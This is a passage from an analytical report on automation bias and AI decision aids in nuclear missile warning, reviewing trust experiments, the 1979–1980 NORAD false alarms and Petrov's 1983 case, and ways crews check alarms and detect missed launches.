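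The least certain part of the argument is how far trust keeps growing over months and years. Stein expects people to become desensitised and to lose the skills needed for checking, but is writing about AI that helps review nuclear power plant safety, where large-scale use has barely begun. Stein also notes that people would soon abandon an unreliable tool, so the danger comes from tools reliable enough to stay in use.

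### Failing to check and deferring after checking

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow a wrong output because they never look at the other evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. Saving effort explains the weak form, but the strong form requires people to believe that the machine is more likely to be right than they are.

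Their main example of strong bias is an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own estimate with a conflicting one from the AI. The switch improved the estimate in 29 cases, but in the other 38, about 7 per cent of all cases, it replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the experts give up correct estimates more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

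More checking would correct the weak form but not necessarily the strong one. If a warning officer has seen an empty radar screen and still believes the software, another reminder to look at the radar may not help. A centre also cannot rely on what its crews say they would do. Stein describes pilots who said a false automated alert would not make them shut down an engine, but who then shut one down in a simulator because of such an alert.

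### Overconfidence in oneself

*Overconfidence* means being surer of a judgement than its track record warrants. Operators can be overconfident in their own judgement or in the detector's. When the two disagree, operators who are too sure of themselves may dismiss a correct alarm, while those who are too sure of the detector may accept a false one.

When a person and a machine agree, the person becomes more confident in both. *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024) describes two experiments in which people decided whether to fire a simulated drone missile at a target and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their choice and felt significantly more certain of it. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports that participants in a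 workshop on nuclear crises embraced AI when it supported their existing views and dismissed it when it contradicted them. The workshop was a structured discussion around a simulation rather than a controlled test, but this kind of selective trust would be dangerous in a tense week, when a crew already half expects an attack.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest study of security officials' confidence in their own judgement. At four military colleges, 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners made 63,130 judgements about how likely statements were to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most answers were percentages.

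Statements that the officials considered 90 per cent likely were true about 57 per cent of the time, and those they considered 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they were certain, answering 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Using words instead of numbers made little difference, since statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time.

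Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower score is better, and a person who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. A 90 per cent estimate for statements that are true 57 per cent of the time scores 0.354 on average, while an estimate of 57 per cent would have scored 0.245.

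The officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they were given. For 280 questions, Friedman randomly gave people one of two opposite versions, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 110, an excess of about five percentage points per statement if split evenly. A crew discussing whether "this is an attack" could make the same mistake. Adding five points to a probability of 1 in 10,000 would make it about 500 times too high, although Friedman did not test events that rare.

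Some officials, chosen at random, were briefed on how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took them an average of two minutes to read. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and 91 per cent of the improvement came from being more cautious. They still did worse than someone answering 50 per cent every time. Each official took only one survey, so the study cannot show how long the effect lasted.

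These were quick survey answers, and people take more care over real decisions. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. He thinks a lack of feedback partly explains the officials' overconfidence. Warning crews get feedback on launches but not on nuclear attacks, so they probably judge launches better than attacks. The survey did not involve AI, so it cannot show whether overconfident officials would rely on a detector or overrule it.

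### Who follows an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice from AI. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

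In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and the survey described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how the survey described its source.

Reliance on the AI was highest among people who knew a little about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. In their model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with modest scores, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. They argue that people with modest scores know enough to feel they understand AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

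Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The curve therefore shows how much people relied on AI, and only indirectly how often they relied on it wrongly. Horowitz and Kahn found that among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background were better at telling good advice from bad. Of the switches that either corrected or introduced an error in this group, the share that corrected one rose with AI background from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

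If learning about AI moves a person along this curve, a short introductory course could make a cautious crew member rely on AI too much. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it did not test whether learning has this effect. It also included few experts, since only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The results also fit the idea that self-confidence reduces reliance on the machine. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. But the practice score measures skill as well as confidence, and skilled people have good reason to rely less on advice that is wrong half the time.

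### Cadets compared with civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To look for automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

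| | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model's estimate of how often people followed wrong advice when they received it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of figures for automation bias differ because they use different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and so could not have misled anyone. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from only the 870 trials with wrong advice, analysed with a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice score. About half of the advice was wrong, so counting only those trials roughly doubles the rates. The higher figures are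 the better measure of the danger to an operator when the machine errs. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues describe the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The counts suggest that this row overstates aversion. If the advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, they kept their first answer in 229 of about 258 such trials. Many of those first answers must already have been correct, so in those trials the cadets were agreeing with the AI.

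A rough correction can use the cadets' accuracy during practice, which was 77 per cent. If their first answers in the easy trials were equally good, about 59 of the 258 were wrong. The cadets corrected about 29 of these and kept about 30 despite right advice. That is still more than the 20 cases in which they followed wrong advice, but the margin is small. Time pressure probably made their first answers worse than during practice, which would mean they rejected right advice more often.

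The same correction casts doubt on the finding that cadets and civilians were equally averse. The civilians got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing. On the same assumptions, when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, civilians kept their answer about 80 per cent of the time and cadets about 50 per cent. The cadets may therefore have been better at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

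The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were less likely to think it was more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training explain these differences, but say they cannot prove it. The experiment did not assign anyone to training. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

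The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in the experiment the advice was no more likely to be right when the adviser was described that way. If crews trust a system more because they are told it is well tested, that claim needs to be accurate.

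### A false warning in a simulated crisis

Only one of these experiments put people in a situation like Petrov's in 1983, where a machine warned of an attack that other evidence did not indicate. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes this experiment, which was part of an undergraduate thesis. The 113 participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had 1 minute 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

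After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators pointed to low risk. Participants who had an AI adviser saw it put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommend a pre-emptive strike. Tao had written the AI's outputs in advance and divided the participants into three groups:

| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
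|---|---|
| AI that had been right in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had given one clearly excessive warning earlier | 9.1% |

Four good results more than tripled the launch rate, and one visible failure removed the increase. Tao suggests that operators should experience such failures in training.

The experiment was small. The percentages and the total of 113 participants fit groups of 35, 34 and 44, which would mean that 11, 3 and 4 people launched. On those figures, the difference between the always-right AI and no AI is about 23 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 4 to 41 points. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that the effect exists but little evidence of how large it is. About one person in eleven launched a nuclear strike without any AI advice and with little sign of danger, so participants were probably much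 readier to launch than real officials would be.

No group in Tao's experiment received the same warning from a human adviser, and Tao acknowledges that people might have followed a credible human just as readily. If so, the experiment measured how people respond to trusted advice in general.

It is also unclear whether seeing the AI fail taught participants to compare its warnings with the indicators or simply made them stop believing it. Either would lead them to reject a false warning. To tell the two apart, Tao would have needed another crisis in which the AI correctly warned of a real danger. Only participants who had learned to check the indicators would accept that warning. The earlier failure was also the same kind of error as the final one and came only minutes before it, so seeing it may do little to prepare an operator for a different fault, or for an attack that the software misses.

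### What carries over to a real crew

The West Point results suggest that crews may reject correct advice at least as often as they accept wrong advice. In a warning centre, rejecting a correct alarm could mean missing an attack. People have caught past false missile warnings in time, which is some evidence that crews are willing to doubt the system. But those crews worked with systems that were wrong often enough to keep them suspicious, and a detector that rarely raised a false alarm would give crews less reason to doubt it.

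Neither experiment measured omission errors, in which people overlook what a machine has missed. At West Point, participants who received no advice could not revise their first answer, and in Tao's final crisis the AI always warned of an attack. The evidence for omission errors comes from studies in other fields, such as the prescribing experiment. Experience may not protect crews from these errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study of airline cockpits in which experienced pilots were more prone to them than inexperienced ones.

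Studies disagree on whether people trust AI more than they trust human advisers. In the West Point comparison, it made little difference to cadets or civilians whether advice came from an AI or an analyst. The source did matter in a cooperation game that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Among players who had judged their partner very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when advice labelled as AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. If people follow a trusted colleague as readily as they follow AI, a confident duty officer could pass on the software's mistake to everyone on a conference call.

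Higher stakes could make real crews more careful. Tao points out that if people follow AI mainly to save effort, they should try harder when lives depend on the decision. The drone experiments give some reason to doubt this. Beforehand, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a strike, and urged them to treat the task as real. Participants still changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to 50 per cent. However, no lives were actually at stake, and participants had seen each target for less than a second.

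Real conditions could also make the bias worse. Tao's participants could read all 25 indicators, but a real system might combine thousands, too many for anyone to review in time. Stress and heavy workload make independent checking harder. Teamwork does not solve the problem by itself. Stein cites an experiment in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

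Researchers also disagree about how much training helps against automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from earlier research that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Tao's results and Stein's review of aviation suggest that experiencing deliberate failures reduces it. Both could be right, because training could reduce the bias without preventing it, and experiencing a failure may teach people more than hearing that failures are possible.

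The biggest difference between these experiments and a warning centre is how long people use the AI. Tao's participants had seen the AI succeed four times, and the aircraft test took the cadets about 12 minutes. A warning officer may work with the same detector for years and never see it make a serious mistake. If the feedback loop between trust and checking works as Stein expects, that officer will be more biased than anyone in these experiments. To find out, a centre would have to test the same people when they first use the detector and again after years of routine success.

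## Checking an alarm in the minutes available

When an alarm sounds, a crew has a few minutes to find out whether missiles are flying. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are the best evidence of how people do this, because many of the memos that officials wrote afterwards are now public. Investigators needed days or months to look for the causes, and in one case they could never reproduce the failure. The crews could dismiss the alarms much sooner because they only needed good evidence that no attack was under way, not an explanation of the fault.

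### Five checks and their limits

That evidence can come from five checks, starting with the quickest.

1. *Is the equipment healthy, and is anyone running a test?* A known fault or a scheduled test can explain an alarm within seconds. On 6 March 1980 an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and a satellite ground station sent out test data as if they were real. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), everyone recognised the problem at once, because all users had 72 hours' notice of the test and shared an open voice line. But a healthy sensor can still pick up something harmless that looks like a missile.
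2. *Do the raw data show the event?* Raw data here means what each sensor reports before a central computer combines the reports. If the central display shows 200 missiles and working sensors show none, the error arose somewhere after the sensors. This check cannot expose an error in the sensor itself, because the false event is then in the raw data too.
3. *Do other sensors and command posts agree?* A second sensor can expose a fault or a misreading in the first, but its silence means nothing until the missile should have come into its view. For an ICBM and a ground radar, that takes ten minutes or more. Agreement between command posts proves little if they all receive the same feed.
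4. *Does the attack make sense?* The crew looks at the number of missiles, their timing and where they are heading. This can expose an impossible attack, such as one in which missiles land before they could have arrived. It cannot rule out a small or strange attack, because the crew can only compare the warning with its own idea of what an enemy would do.
5. *What does the political situation suggest?* Calm relations make an attack less likely and justify asking for more evidence. They cannot show whether a missile is in the air, and a government planning a surprise attack would prefer to launch it in a quiet week.

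The second check can provide much stronger evidence against a report of a large attack than against a report of a small one. Suppose satellites have a 90 per cent chance of detecting each missile, independently of the others. They would miss a single missile one time in ten, so detecting nothing cuts the odds of a one-missile attack by a factor of ten. They would practically never miss all of 200 missiles unless the satellites or their data links had failed. If the chance of an unnoticed failure is 1 in 1,000, detecting nothing cuts the odds of a mass attack by a factor of about 1,000. Improving that figure would take a better health check rather than more sensitive satellites.

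### Test data on the live screens, 9 November 1979

The simulated raid of 9 November 1979 appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents. The screens showed 1,400 ballistic missiles, the Archive reports elsewhere.

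Comparing command posts did not help, because they all showed the attack. The attack did not look odd either. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes it as an unmistakable all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

Raw sensor data showed that the alarm was false, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memo to President Carter. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded the memo to his superiors in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). SAC and the Pentagon received satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD. Within 60 seconds, officials at both places had noticed that the direct data did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches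 and the radars showed no submarine missiles. Staff at NORAD began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute.

Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that there was no attack, and that the test data had run for three minutes. The six- and eight-minute figures may differ because Brown counted to the conference's judgement and the foundation to NORAD's formal assessment.

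By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off from Andrews Air Force Base without him. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) likewise describes a full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, which gives his account more weight, but as defence secretary he also had reason to reassure the president.

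Carter wrote on Brown's memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that it was impossible to tell from the memo what had happened. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that after four months of tests NORAD's investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

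### A faulty chip, 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each message had a space for the number of attacking missiles, normally filled with zeros. In June 1980 a faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, explains that this was hard to see from NORAD because its own display received the data by another route and never showed a false count. NORAD's staff could therefore tell callers that they saw no missiles, but Hart and Goldwater found that the staff had no way of knowing what their system was sending out.

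The timeline of 3 June below combines those two accounts with the clock times in Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper. The accounts differ by a minute or so in places.

| Minutes after SAC's first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200. SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of any launch |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
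| 3 to 4 | NORAD reports all clear. SAC's screen clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference. Soon afterwards the screen there shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed already |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
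| 24 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| About 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 to 33 | The conference ends, and a minute later SAC ends its alert |

The crews recognised the error in two to three minutes, according to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980). Their boards showed sensor reports alongside the computer's count, and the duty officers were suspicious from the start because the sensors had detected nothing. Hart and Goldwater, whose staff interviewed Air Force personnel, give two more reasons for disbelief: the counts followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts.

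Yet the alert lasted another half hour. New false counts kept appearing, and the conference continued while the command posts looked for their source, although by then everyone thought the counts were wrong. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically set off precautions, and an aircraft took off as a result. The president's emergency command aircraft also taxied into position for take-off before a watch officer stopped it, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. In *Missile Warning Incident*, written the day after the alarm, Brzezinski still could not tell Carter what had triggered it.

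A crew needs a rule for closing an alarm whose cause it does not know. If the sensors are working and have shown no attack after enough time to detect one, the crew can end the alert, and the search for the fault can continue afterward.

The best-known story about these alarms probably took place on the same night. In Robert Gates's memoir, Odom phoned Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again with a figure of 2,200. He called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president, to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits Gates's account better, because the first false display that night appeared at about 2:26 a.m. and SAC's count went from 200 to 2,020.

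Three days later, NORAD deliberately reproduced the error by running its computers in the same configuration. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate command centre's showed 2,020. A program that NORAD had installed to catch a repeat did not stop the false data. After two minutes, SAC again sent crews to start their engines. At three and a half minutes, NORAD formally reported that there was no attack, and a display conference ended half a minute later, but SAC stayed on alert until minute 17. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, notes that this time nobody called a threat assessment conference.

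SAC knew about the earlier fault but reacted again because of how it protected its bombers. In the 1950s and 1960s it had kept some of them in the air at all times. By 1980 they waited on the ground, and Brown argued that crews therefore had to respond to any warning, however unlikely it looked. Starting the engines is easy to reverse, and Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent. But because SAC responded to any warning, the five checks could not have prevented this first response, which came at about the same time as the crews recognised the error.

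### When the sensor itself is wrong

In November 1979 and June 1980, the false data entered the system after the sensors, so checking the sensors directly showed that the data was false. That check fails if a sensor has misread something real.

On 3 October 1979 one of three radars on the West Coast reported, with high confidence, a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom listened to the call from four in the morning and described it in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system", and Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that were left. The Pentagon duty officer decided not to call in Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact had passed, although Odom thought the rules strictly required it.

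The health check had come back clean, and did so again afterwards, but "high confidence in the system" meant only that the equipment seemed to be working. Two days later, *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) reported no evidence of a malfunction. A Soviet object falling out of orbit was a possible cause, but the radar's software was supposed to recognise such objects. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to a falling rocket body. A few weeks before, a different radar had made a similar report, also with high confidence, and it too was accurately tracking a falling object.

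The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, when the satellite system reported sunlight as five missiles, was a harder case of the same kind. The sensors had detected real light, so checking that they were working and had received a signal would have supported the alarm. Petrov had to rely on the later checks. He doubted that an attack would be so small, and he waited for other evidence, which never came, instead of passing the warning on as real.

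Public accounts of that night come mainly from what Petrov and other officers said years later, so there is no reliable timeline like the American ones. The known accounts do not describe Soviet nuclear forces taking any action. Petrov later said he had never been sure the alarm was false. His argument about the number of missiles depended on the assumption that an American attack would be massive. It would have failed against a small attack or a false alarm showing hundreds of missiles, like the one at NORAD in 1979.

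Sometimes a crew can only wait, as on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, when the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands. One of them might have landed in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, writes that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the president's emergency aircraft started rolling in the same minute. Odom thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but found it prudent after hearing the call.

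The political check played a smaller part in these cases than one might expect. None of the official accounts lists calm relations among a crew's reasons for dismissing an alarm. Relations were bad by June 1980, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, but the crews still disbelieved their screens within minutes. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks they were also lucky, because officials might have been jumpier and launched the bombers in a serious confrontation or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment. A missile test would also have weakened the raw-data check, because the sensors would have shown real launches.

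### What the conference counts prove

All 3,703 routine display conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted began with something a sensor had picked up or with a change to the sensors. Their count leaves out false data from computers and communications equipment because NORAD kept no record of such incidents before June 1980, though its spokesmen estimated that there were two or three a year.

Documents now public show at least six cases of false data from inside the system in the seven months from 9 November 1979: that day's alarm, one case each on 5 and 6 March, a six-second burst of false counts on 28 May, and the two in June. Three of them involved test data, which the spokesmen may not have had in mind. Two of the six led to a threat assessment conference, compared with apparently only two of the 147 possibly threatening detections by sensors, those of October 1979 and March 1980. The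 numbers are small, but they suggest that internal errors were much more likely than sensor detections to reach senior officers. An inspector should count these errors separately, because thousands of routine sensor events would otherwise hide them.

No missile attack conference had ever met by the time of the report, so critics argue that campaigners exaggerate the danger of false alarms. An article at the defence site Warrior Maven makes this argument against former Defense Secretary William Perry and Tom Collina, who want to scrap land-based missiles. Its author has found nobody, in some 40 years of nuclear seminars, who knows of a conference in which a president had to consider using nuclear weapons. The article wrongly adds that no threat conference has ever met, since Hart and Goldwater list four. But its main point agrees with their conclusion that the United States had not been close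 to nuclear war in June 1980 and that the people in the system had worked as they should.

The record is good evidence that people usually stop a false alarm early, but weaker evidence about how often they would fail. If four threat assessment conferences all end without going further, the chance that the next one will escalate could still be as high as about 50 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Odom wrote that he received such calls two or three times a year. Ten years at that rate, or about 25 calls without escalation, would lower the upper limit only to about 11 per cent. Escalation to the president would still be far from a launch, so neither figure is an estimate of the risk of war.

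No alarm reached the top level, a missile attack conference, but under the White House procedures of the late 1970s, a medium or high assessment from NORAD during a threat assessment conference would have led straight to one. Brown advised officials to say publicly that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. A few days earlier, however, he had privately told Carter that the June incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computer system and that he considered the situation very serious. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

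### Would an AI's mistake give itself away?

False alarms from an AI may be harder to recognize than those of June 1980, when the erratic missile counts looked wrong. An AI's false alarm would probably show a plausible number of missiles on plausible paths. If the same program also merges all the data into one picture and sends it to every command post, the posts will agree with each other even when the picture is wrong.

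The timeline of 3 June only partly supports the first half of this argument. SAC's count had jumped from two to 200 in 18 seconds, which was odd. But the 2,020 ICBMs did not appear until minute six, and the Pentagon's screen showed no threatening missiles until minute 12. If Brown is right that the officers recognised the error within two to three minutes, most of the contradictions came too late to explain how they did so. The silent sensors must have mattered more. The contradictions may even have prolonged the alert, since the crews had to explain each new false count.

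The November 1979 false alarm is a better test, because the false attack was plausible, complete and the same everywhere. Officials still noticed within a minute that it was wrong. A plausible error is therefore not enough to fool a crew that can see the sensors directly. An error can also look convincing without any machine learning. In the 1983 alarm, the Soviet system reported false launches in the same form it would have used for real ones.

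The second half of the argument is stronger. In both American cases the crews succeeded because they could compare information straight from the sensors with information processed by NORAD, and see that the two disagreed. A program that combined the two before anyone saw them might have displayed the conflict. It might also have discarded the sensors that showed no attack as faulty and reported an attack with slightly reduced confidence, leaving the crew nothing to compare. Even simple engineering changes can remove such clues. After 6 June, NORAD switched to a backup computer that gave all the command centres the same information, which avoided the faulty equipment but also made their screens less likely to disagree.

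Software can merge data without hiding contradictions. It can compare the number of missiles on the main display with the number each sensor has detected, faster than a person can. On 3 June, this comparison would have shown 200 missiles on the display and zero detected by the sensors. Software is dangerous when it resolves such a conflict without alerting the crew. An inspector can test for this by feeding in a recorded conflict between two sources and checking whether the crew can still see what each source reported. If they can't, they have lost the check that worked best in 1979 and 1980.

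AI can also affect the political check through the intelligence reports that staff use to judge whether an attack is likely. In 2026, according to CNN, an intelligence report prepared with the help of a chatbot nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. The incident shows that AI-assisted text can come close to causing a military confrontation even when no sensor is involved. It was not a missile warning, so it does not show how a warning crew would treat a false launch report. If a similar intelligence report reached a warning centre in a tense week, the staff could raise their estimate of the chance of an attack before any alarm sounded. They would need to know which of the report's statements came from an identified source and which came from a chatbot.

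### An AI that looks for reasons to doubt an alarm

The opposite proposal is to use AI to find evidence that an alarm is false. The software Agahi suggests for spotting broken sensors would be one part of this. A fuller version would start as soon as an alarm sounded. It would look for scheduled tests, compare every display with the sensors that feed it, check the alarm against the positions of the sun and of objects falling out of orbit, and work out whether the reported missiles could have flown that far in the time. Then it would give the crew a short list of any contradictions.

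Such a program would have found plenty to flag in the American computer failures. In November 1979 it could have reported that the satellites had detected no launch. On 3 June 1980 it could have reported that ICBMs need about 30 minutes to arrive, while the Pentagon's screen showed 220 of them as having landed less than half an hour after the first sign of trouble. But people noticed those errors quickly without it. Crews would need more help with the sensor errors of October 1979 and September 1983, and the program might have found little in those cases. The radar software of 1979 was already supposed to recognise falling objects. A check for reflected sunlight would have helped Petrov only if its designers had thought of that problem beforehand.

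If the program finds no contradiction, the alarm is more likely to be real, and a crew needs to know by how much. Suppose the program finds a convincing contradiction in 90 per cent of false alarms, and wrongly finds one in 1 per cent of real attacks. In the invented crisis used earlier, an alarm had a 9 per cent chance of being real. Finding a contradiction would lower that to about 0.1 per cent, and finding none would raise it to about 50 per cent. In the quiet-period example, where one alarm in 10,000 was real, finding none would raise the chance only to about 1 in 1,000. In that case, a crew could easily take the message "no evidence of a false alarm" as confirmation of an attack, even though an attack would still be very unlikely.

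The 1 per cent matters too, because it is the share of real attacks that the program would help a crew to dismiss. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater raised the related question of whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. A program that searches for faults will sometimes find a real but irrelevant one. For example, one radar may have a broken part on the day of an attack while other sensors detect the missiles correctly. A chatbot asked for reasons to doubt an alarm may also produce some for any alarm.

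A centre can limit this risk by requiring each reason to be something a crew member can confirm in seconds, such as a zero on a particular radar's own display. It can also test the program on real missile launches. If the program wrongly explained away none of 300 real launches, the true rate of this error would probably be below 1 per cent. As with the detector, that result would still be weak evidence of how the program would perform in an actual attack.

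The time the program saved would depend on the centre's procedures. In November 1979 the first doubts came within a minute, so detecting the contradictions faster could have saved less than a minute. The rest of the delay was the time people took to agree. On 3 June NORAD reported all clear after about three minutes, but the alert lasted another 30 minutes. A program that found the fault instantly would have shortened that alert only if someone had been allowed to end it on the program's evidence.

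## Finding out what the system has missed

A crew can check an alarm, but a missed launch leaves the screen unchanged, so nobody looks for the error and the centre may never learn of it.

Routine records omit misses as well. Suppose a centre investigates a year's 100 alarms and finds that 90 came from real launches. The software may have caught every launch that year, or it may have missed another 90 and caught only half. The records would look the same either way, because staff investigated only the events that raised an alarm. Software retrained on those cases may keep missing the same kinds of launch, because the examples include none of the missed launches. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction treats an unreported launch as a mission failure, but staff can record that failure only if they learn of the launch some other way.

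When a detector raises no alarm, it is also right almost all the time, however bad it is. In the invented quiet-period example, one event in 10 million was an attack, so a broken detector that never raised an alarm would still classify 9,999,999 of every 10 million events correctly. No crew could tell from experience whether their detector worked, because the chance that silence hides an attack would be 1 in 10 million per event with the broken detector and 1 in 10 billion with the working one. Stein warns that people come to treat a machine's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong, although the silence may only reflect the detector's limits or gaps in its training data.

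### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Researchers distinguish between *compliance* with an alarm system, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* on it, which means holding back from action as long as it doesn't. In a warning centre, an officer who starts checking at every alarm shows high compliance, and one who stops looking at the raw sensor data because the software has raised no alarm shows high reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, tested whether the two are independent.

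In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance, which depends on how many alarms are real, and misses should reduce reliance, which depends on how often silence means nothing is wrong. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, where people flew a simulated drone under a heavy workload. One group had no automated monitor for the aircraft's systems, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were right 60 per cent of the time, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, and the results fitted the theory.

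In other drone experiments with unreliable aids, pilots handled system failures worse when the aid gave false alarms. They did worse on their other tasks when the aid missed failures, probably because they had to keep checking the gauges themselves.

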